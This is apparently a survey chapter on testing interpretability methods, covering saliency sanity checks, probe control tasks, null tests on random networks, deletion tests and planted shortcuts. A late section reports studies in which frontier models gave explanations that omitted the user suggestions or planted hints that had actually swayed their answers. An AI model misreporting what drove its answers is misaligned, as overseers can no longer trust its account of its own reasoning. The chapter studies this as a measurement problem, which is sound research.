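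In one task, each image contained a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both. In another task, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. Plain gradients did equally well.

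These results rest on looking at example maps, a kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues warn against. Still, a viewer is unlikely to imagine the difference between a map that highlights a digit and one that highlights the circle next to it. Guided backpropagation evidently responds to what a network has learned, at least when the task forces the network to ignore part of the picture. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes that a failed test doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. The failure may instead reflect tendencies built into the network's architecture, which produce convincing maps for some combinations of method and task.

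Yona and Greenfeld criticize the test but accept the principle that a method independent of the model can't explain the model. The original finding also still holds for ordinary single-object pictures, where a viewer can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything. Their main worry is that the test is too lenient, since both methods pass it on carefully designed tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

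The result of a weight-randomisation test also depends on the measure used to compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test on an image transformer in which one method's maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of −0.163, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by about as much as chance would produce. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the method had clearly failed. Cosine similarity is high whenever two maps are smooth and positive. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three patches in opposite orders. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index for a related reason, citing a finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation.

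### Null tests on text

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that randomising a model's layers changed integrated gradients more for text than for images. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and then randomised its layers from the top down. The typical cosine similarity between the original and new scores was close to zero, whereas integrated gradients had kept the outline of the object when they randomised an image network. The scores also looked quite different when they trained BERT on shuffled labels.

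They attribute the difference to how words are scored. A pixel's score includes the pixel's brightness as a factor, so the picture remains visible in the saliency map, while a word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries that have no visible pattern. With random gradients, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the remainder has little to do with the word.

So integrated gradients avoids one specific criticism on text. But the evidence comes from a small classifier and about ten example sentences, and cancellation makes the test easier to pass because noisy scores rarely resemble the originals. The terms in gradient size can't cancel, so that method would need its own test. The experiment also provides little evidence about maps for long generated answers, where the model's own earlier words have much of the influence.

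### Probes that learn random labels

A probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model based on recurrent networks. To measure how much such a probe could learn on its own, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained a second probe to predict those tags. Each word kept the same tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as a comma.

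The random tag has to stay the same each time a word appears. If it changed with every occurrence, no probe could predict it on new sentences and the comparison would be empty. With fixed tags, a probe can succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two results selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

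| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one learns random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore mostly evidence of its own capacity. Shrinking it to 10 units lowers that accuracy very little and makes the result easier to trust. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation.

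Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. On real tags, a linear probe was nearly as accurate on a network whose recurrent layers were untrained (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for ELMo's. This suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network and had to use other information in the trained one.

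*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that, because the tags in a control task are random, any success must come from the probe. The activations encode which word is present, which is most of what the task requires. A high control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can read word identity from the activations. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

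The control also has to account for the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

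*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. This is slightly too strong, because high selectivity rules out only the kind of memorising that the control task measures.

Contrast pairs that have nothing to do with honesty will still yield an "honesty" reading vector, just as random pictures yield a concept vector in TCAV, so a researcher has to show that the vector works on new examples. For statements about cities, a suitable control would give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. If a probe scored 95% on truth and 90% on these random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) would be only 5 points, and it might well be recognising city names. The probe can't rely on memorised names if it is tested on cities absent from the training examples.

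### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions compared. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

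*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a form that is harder to correct. In its simplest demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews go through a BERT model with random weights, and some activation patterns correlate "significantly" with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes that result. It does not help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

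The paper collects such cases from across the field, including ones involving saliency maps and probes. It also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Interventions alone don't prevent these false findings. In toy models, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that explained the same behaviour, even when the network was random. Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction, a method that matches a proposed algorithm to a network by intervening on its activations, can also find a match in random networks.

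As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative. The researcher computes some measure of success $T$, such as probe accuracy, on the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator is one plus the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. If 3 out of 100 do, the estimate is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them do as well as the trained one.

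The paper applies this test to three probes. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model, the final layers clearly beat the random baseline, though the gain was modest.

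Besides randomising every weight, a researcher can scramble a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a half-trained version of the model. Each tests something different. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this doesn't work for a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations. Rotation preserves every linear distinction, so the probe would do just as well as before, and a real finding would look like a failure.

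The paper proposes that researchers state an alternative as part of a larger practice, in which they also declare what questions about the network an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For a sycophancy direction, the questions might be how far the Yes-over-No gap moves when activations are shifted in various directions. The explanation would be a single direction, and the error would be the difference between the predicted and measured gaps. The researcher would then report the remaining error, how much the direction changes when it is computed from new contrast pairs, and whether other directions fit equally well.

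More data can't always settle which of two explanations is correct. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off B leaves the output correct, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour, but switching off A supports B equally well. Repeating these tests on more inputs won't separate the two explanations. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does separate them, because the output becomes 1, whereas it would stay 0 if B alone explained the behaviour.

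The paper argues that even for people who value interpretability methods for their practical results, a benchmark score without a null test or an estimate of uncertainty can be an artefact. That seems right if the claim is that a particular vector improved the model. Steering a random network would show little because its output is already gibberish, so a steering test needs a comparison in the trained model, such as a competing target. Researchers studying whether a model recognises that it is being tested can use control vectors for unrelated concepts.

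### Why a random network is still readable

The comparison with the salmon breaks down at one point. A dead fish doesn't process the photographs, but a random network does process its input. Suppose the word "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "awful" has (0, 1), and a layer multiplies each embedding by a table of random weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -1.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an untrained network turns "good" into (0.3, 0.8) and "awful" into (−1.2, 0.5). The numbers are arbitrary, but they differ for each word. A probe trained on labelled reviews soon learns that a positive first number goes with a positive review. It learns the sentiment from the labels, so the network only has to keep the words distinct. Random layers usually do this, which is why a probe could find parts of speech in the untrained recurrent network.

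In the test on Pythia, the paper randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. Much of the geographic information that the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings.

If a probe can also read a property from a random network, its success on the trained model doesn't show that the layers learned to compute that property. The trained model may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the layers that failed this test for parts of speech still contain that information, but much of it was already present in the embeddings. A similar saliency map on a random network also doesn't prove the map unfaithful. The random network's output does depend on the digit's pixels, and black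 pixels, which have a value of zero, contribute nothing to gradient times input in any network.

None of the paper's three experiments tested a truth or honesty direction, which should be harder to find in a random network. For example, four statements might place Paris in France, Tokyo in Japan, Paris in Japan and Tokyo in France. Each name appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. A probe that only added up a score for each word would give the two true statements the same combined total as the two false ones, so it could never rank both true statements above both false ones. The network has to combine the city with the country for a probe to separate them. Random layers also combine words, in arbitrary ways, but an untrained network has no information about where an unfamiliar city is.

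A truth direction that works on new cities is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. A stricter baseline would keep the trained embeddings, which may already place "Beijing" near "China", and randomise only the layers. A direction that beat this baseline might still follow the association between the names instead of the statement's truth, as Marks and Tegmark feared, because a trained network learns both.

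## Removing words and altering features to test saliency scores

A saliency map can pass every null test and still give high scores to the wrong words. A more direct check is to remove the highest-scoring words from the text and run the model again. If those words mattered as much as their scores suggest, the model should become less confident in its original answer.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

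DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two measures on this idea. Let $r$ be the words that a method scores highest in a text $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words, and $p(r)$ is the probability when the input contains only those words. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the Sydney prompt with probability 0.90. Removing the top words lowers this to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only the top words gives 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

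A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier prompt, either of two sentences is enough to make the model agree. If the map picks out only one of them, it identifies enough evidence for the answer but not all of it. Keeping just that sentence preserves the answer, so sufficiency is 0, which is good. Removing it also preserves the answer, because the other sentence is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is bad.

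DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They scored agreement with those marks separately, because such agreement shows only whether an explanation is plausible. They called the best way to test faithfulness an open question.

### Text unlike anything in training

Removing half the words from the Sydney prompt leaves fragments that resemble almost nothing in the model's training data, which makes the input out-of-distribution. The probability of "Yes" may fall because the model has lost a word it relied on, or because the input is strange. Steering raises a similar concern, since it puts the model into internal states that no prompt produces.

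Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the objection but think the usual argument for it is too weak. For a single trained model, they say, changing the words undoubtedly caused the fall. They are concerned about how people interpret the fall, because people expect a saliency map to reflect what the model learned from its data. That data does little to determine how the model treats inputs unlike any of it, so the model's response to them depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights.

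Their example is a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. The model never saw a mask while training for this task, so the training data doesn't determine how it rates one. Suppose it rates "wonderful" as positive with a probability of 0.95 and the mask with a probability of 0.90. The word's importance is the difference, 0.05. A model from another training run might rate the mask at 0.30, which would make the importance 0.65, although both models learned the same thing about "wonderful".

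Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing its embedding with zeros, inserting a mask, averaging over likely substitutes, and blocking attention to it. Some disturbed the model a little less than others, but changing how the model was trained helped far more.

In a test called ROAR, Hooker and colleagues remove the features with the highest saliency scores from the training examples, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. However, ROAR can only be used to evaluate a large set of maps together, not the map for one prompt. It also measures the accuracy of a different model, which may have learned to use words that the original ignored.

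Hase and colleagues instead use both complete and incomplete texts to train the model they want to explain. They add to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six classification datasets and made the models much more stable when words were missing. The scores then describe the model that will be used, provided its developer agreed to train it this way. It may still behave differently from a normally trained model, since it was also trained to predict the label from a few words.

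Using models trained like this, Hase and colleagues tested how well existing methods find the words that matter. They compared these methods with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, and gave every method the same amount of computation. Integrated gradients and other popular methods did not consistently beat random search across the datasets. The only method that did was the researchers' own search procedure, which improves several candidate sets in parallel. Search has an advantage in this test because it directly optimises the score being measured. Even so, a user who can rerun the model many times has little reason to prefer a gradient method for finding these words.

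### A model trained to read masks

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this kind of training to a whole language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to fill in randomly masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varied widely, so the training texts ranged from nearly complete to nearly empty. To score the tokens in a prompt, they use integrated gradients with the mask's embedding as the reference input. They argue that an ordinary model never learned to treat the usual references, such as zero embeddings, as missing information.

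This largely answers the objection for tests that replace whole tokens with masks. It works less well for integrated gradients, which passes through embeddings partway between the mask and the real token. Training never produces these embeddings, because masking either replaces a token completely or leaves it alone, though Madsen and colleagues describe them as states the model was trained on.

Masking a word also differs from deleting it, because the mask marks where a word is missing. If a researcher masks "capital" in "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the model may predict the word from the rest of the sentence and produce much the same output. The word then gets a low score even if deleting it would have changed the answer.

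Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful score. The model must have been prepared for the change used to test the score, and the score must predict that change's effect within a stated tolerance. Training with masks is meant to meet the first condition. Their four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they provide no evidence that the model's token scores meet the second condition.

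### When a method wins by keeping more words

Tests that avoid a hard cut between important and unimportant words have a different flaw. In the "soft" tests that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each word's saliency score is the probability of keeping it. The test keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80% of runs and replaces its embedding with zeros in the rest. Soft sufficiency measures how much closer the resulting predictions are to the model's original ones than predictions made with the whole text zeroed out. Soft comprehensiveness instead uses the score as the probability of removing a word, and measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. Higher values are better on both measures.

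Huang and Chan pointed out in January 2026 that a method can improve its test results just by giving higher scores. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the words in the same order, but the soft sufficiency test keeps two words on average for the first method and only 1.2 for the second, so the first will tend to look more faithful. The soft comprehensiveness test removes more words when scores are higher, which also improves the result.

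The effect was large when they tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on long film reviews:

| Scoring method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods, ahead of every established one, because they kept the most text.

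Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the test keeps the same share $\pi$ of the words for every method:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. In the example above, with $\pi$ set to 0.5, the first method needs no change. The second needs $\alpha = 1/2$, which takes the square root of each score and makes the two methods identical, as they should be. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

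On the corrected sufficiency test, random scores fell to last place on average in both models, a Llama and a Mistral. No method was clearly best, because the other methods' averages were close together, ranging from 0.459 to 0.505 in one model and from 0.419 to 0.467 in the other.

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average on corrected comprehensiveness in both models, but its lead was small in one and depended on a single dataset in the other. In the first model, it scored 0.520, while random scores got 0.499, which beat both gradient size and gradient times input. In the second, it averaged 0.919 over five datasets, but much of that came from a score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Scores can exceed 1 because removing selected words sometimes changes the predictions more than blanking out everything. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averaged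 0.55 and Value Zeroing 0.57.

Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when the test keeps or removes more than about half the words. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who uses a saliency map to find the three or four words that mattered most. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the objection about strange inputs also applies to the corrected test, because it still replaces embeddings with zeros.

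### CAGE's forty wins

CAGE traces a prompt's influence through the text the model has already written. To test its scores, Walker and Ewetz replaced whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the probability of the original output. If the scores rank the sentences well, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small.

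They applied CAGE to five existing scoring methods and compared each with its ordinary version, which counts only direct influence from the prompt. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, two measures of the curve, and two datasets: MorehopQA, which has multi-step questions about long passages, and Facts, in which the model lists some of the facts in its prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 of the resulting comparisons, by an average of 11% and a maximum of 30%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on a set of maths problems, by an average of 16%.

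This consistency is good evidence that indirect influence helps to rank the prompt's sentences. The 40 wins are not independent, though, because both measures summarise the same kind of deletion test. Some of the margins are also tiny. For one method on Facts, the area fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

Each comparison was also between a method with CAGE and the same method without it, so an improvement doesn't show that the resulting map is good in absolute terms. On MorehopQA with the Llama model, adding CAGE to integrated gradients reduced the area from 0.474 to 0.412. A simpler method, which replaces one sentence at a time and measures the fall in probability, got 0.341 without CAGE. That method has an advantage because it scores sentences using the same replacement as the test.

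One of the two measures depends only on how CAGE ranks the prompt's sentences, so it would give the same result if CAGE had given them quite different shares of the credit but ranked them the same way. The other also depends on how well the sizes of the scores match the model's response. Neither tests the arrows that CAGE draws between the sentences the model wrote, so CAGE's wins don't establish Walker and Ewetz's broader claim that it captures the model's causal reasoning.

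After mixing irrelevant sentences into the maths problems, they also measured how evenly the scores covered the original ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40%. A map does well on this measure if it gives every original sentence a similar share of credit, as a person might well expect, even though the model may have relied on some sentences much more than others.

### Disagreement between methods

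Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same answer. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Tests of faithfulness don't establish which method is best, because evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions.

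Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each rests on different choices. Their argument is of little help to a user who wants to know whether the model would still have agreed without the words "I think". Only rerunning the prompt without those words would answer that question.

Agreement between saliency methods is weaker evidence for a result when the methods share an assumption, because they can all be wrong for the same reason. Integrated gradients and gradient times input, for example, both depend on the model's gradients and may use the same reference input.

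### Checking scores for internal features by steering

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether agreement between methods is a sign that their scores are faithful. They scored a model's internal features instead of its input words, then steered those features to measure their effects. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that splits the model's activations at one layer into 32,768 features.

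They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a one-sentence film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. For the main comparison, they kept 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. They increased each feature in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

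They compared scores and effects in two ways. Importance ignores signs and asks whether features with large scores also have large effects. Direction keeps the signs and asks whether the scores correctly show which features push towards "wonderful" and which towards "awful". These are the rank correlations, with an asterisk where the result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests:

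| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The first row combines three methods because they are mathematically identical for a linear probe. For the small network, their importance rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. In this experiment, agreement between methods did not reliably indicate that they were right.

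Part of the gap may come from the design, because the scores explain the probe while steering tests the language model. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review but have little effect on whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately because people want to understand the language model rather than the probe, but it means a perfect explanation of the probe could still fail the steering test.

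The result on direction also has a more specific cause. The table uses scores averaged over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, a feature's average score equals its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in those reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so that difference is largely chance and can easily be negative, which gives the score the opposite sign from the weight. The weight alone had a correlation of 0.410 with direction, so the probe contained useful information that the averaging removed.

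SHAP scores for individual reviews were a better guide to direction than scores averaged over many reviews, though still a weak one. In a test on 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in each review. The individual scores had average correlations with direction of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the small network, while the averaged scores had correlations of −0.311 and −0.438.

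They also edited 100 reviews and checked whether the features whose activations changed got higher scores. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only word that expressed an opinion, it did so 52% of the time, little better than guessing. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

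## Tests where the right answer is known

In a deletion test, researchers don't know beforehand which words should rank highest. They can create a test with a known answer by training a model to depend on a word they choose, then checking whether a saliency method finds it. A comparable test for representation reading is harder to build, because labeling a statement as true or false doesn't tell researchers what the model does with it.

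### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented two tokens, #0 and #1, that did not appear in their data. They copied some film reviews, inserted a token at a random place in each copy, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the review's content. Then they trained a classifier on the original reviews plus these copies, which made the training set 20% larger.

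The researchers had to confirm that the classifier used the shortcut. A classifier that did should correctly label almost every new review containing a planted token, while one trained only on the original data should do no better than guessing on the same reviews. Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, the classifiers trained with the shortcut all scored at least 99.7%, and the others all scored 50%. Since nothing else in the text predicts the label, a faithful saliency map has to rank the planted tokens first.

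In the simplest shortcut, one token determines the label. In the "token in context" version, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens appear and the label depends on which comes first. For these two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that one token alone did not determine it.

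They tested BERT and a recurrent network. The methods included LIME, which removes many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. These are the shares of planted tokens that each method put at the top of its ranking for short film reviews, with zero embeddings as the reference for integrated gradients:

| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
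|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

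The method that works best for one network can work poorly for the other. Gradient times input finds a single planted token every time in the recurrent network but less than a third of the time in BERT. Gradient size is almost perfect for BERT, but in the recurrent network it typically finds only one of the two tokens in a longer shortcut. Results also depend on the type of shortcut and the length of the text. On reviews about ten times as long, gradient times input still found every single token in the recurrent network, but its score for a token in context fell from 0.76 to 0.35.

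Small details of a method can also change its score considerably. Some researchers average the entries of a token's gradient instead of taking its size, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. A gradient of (3, −3), for example, has a size of about 4.2 but an average of 0. Averaging lowers the score for a single token in BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients in BERT, using the mask token as the reference instead of zeros raises the same score from 0.29 to 0.71, while increasing the number of points along the path from 100 to 1,000 barely changes it. Integrated gradients and gradient times input probably give identical results because BERT rescales its embeddings before using them, so the later layers receive the same input along most of the path from zero.

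Bastings and colleagues conclude that gradient size is the better choice for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Their results are less useful for current language models because they tested only two-label classifiers and used a single training run for each result.

The planted tokens also determine the label completely, unlike a user's opinion about Sydney. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a weaker cue in GPT-2's training data by inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, affecting about 0.3% of the training set. Swapping the name from the negative reviews into positive reviews then lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, so the name strongly influenced the model's predictions, but the rest of the review still affected them.

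Because the planted name is only a partial cue, it need not rank first in every review, so Eshuijs and colleagues compared its scores with those of random names in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution finds the attention heads that push the output towards one label and traces their contributions back to the words. It needs one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes this shortcut, so the test favours it, and they acknowledge that it may not work for other kinds of shortcut.

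### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but an engineer who takes over a faulty model does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation with networks trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Before training, they added a signal, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%.

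When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps highlighted it. In the bone-age task, their structural similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.67 for most methods, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. The normal network ignored the tag, but its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. In the dog task, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). As in the null tests, these similarity scores should be treated with some caution, but a highlighted tag was apparently weak evidence that the network relied on it.

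If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, they may look only at X-rays without one. In the bone-age task, the two networks' maps of such images differed somewhat, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for most methods. But the engineer has only one of the networks, so they can't make this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. All the methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

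TCAV, which scores concepts instead of pixels, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they couldn't distinguish the faulty network from the normal one. Likewise, a direction for honesty can't reveal a problem unrelated to honesty. In a study with 200 people, participants who received no warning about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

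*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation and argues that some may detect shortcuts the user does not suspect.

### Hints planted in prompts

With a generative model, researchers can plant a cue in the prompt instead of in the training data. They add a hint that points to one answer and check whether the model would have given that answer without the hint.

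Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turn this into a precise rule. Suppose the user suggests Sydney and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers remove the suggestion and ask four more times. If the model says "Sydney" at most once, they call the suggestion influential. If it says "Sydney" three or four times, they call it not influential, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. They leave out cases with exactly two. The rule applies whether or not the answer is correct.

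Zhou and colleagues tested models' own statements about what they had relied on, and most models did badly. Nine of eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of suggestions that had made no difference. Each model's score is the average of two shares: the influential suggestions it credits and the other suggestions it correctly leaves out. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. No frontier model scored above 0.66.

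A trivial rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion does much better. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model rarely adopts a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. The rule can't distinguish sycophancy from independent agreement, though, so the informative cases are those where the model agrees with the user. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the models' own measured influences, after which they scored 0.85 to 0.90 overall and could partly make that distinction. Training one model to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning worked less well. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50.

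*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar pattern with planted hints. Untrained models almost never mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers, while Claude Opus, shown the same sycophancy transcripts, always cited it as the cause. Training helped a model with 397 billion parameters but not one with 8 billion. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint can shift a model's answers even if its written reasoning never mentions the hint, and proposes restarting the reasoning at different points to find where the shift occurs.

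Zhou and colleagues' labels could also test saliency maps, since the user's suggestion should score higher when it changed the answer. The labels and scores would not match exactly, however. If the model would have answered "Sydney" anyway, the suggestion is labeled non-influential, even though it may have made "Sydney" more probable. A saliency method that divides credit between redundant causes would reasonably give the suggestion some credit.

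The right map also depends on which influence the researcher wants to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is translating a sentence about a black dog and has written "Le chien est". For the next word, "noir", integrated gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" if the model's own words can receive credit, and to "black" if only the prompt can. Both maps may be correct, so a researcher who plants a hint has to specify which influence the map should show before marking it wrong.

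### Does a truth direction track truth?

When researchers train a model to rely on a planted cue, they know what the model uses. With a dataset of true and false statements, they know only which statements are true, so a direction that separates the two groups may track truth or any other difference between them.

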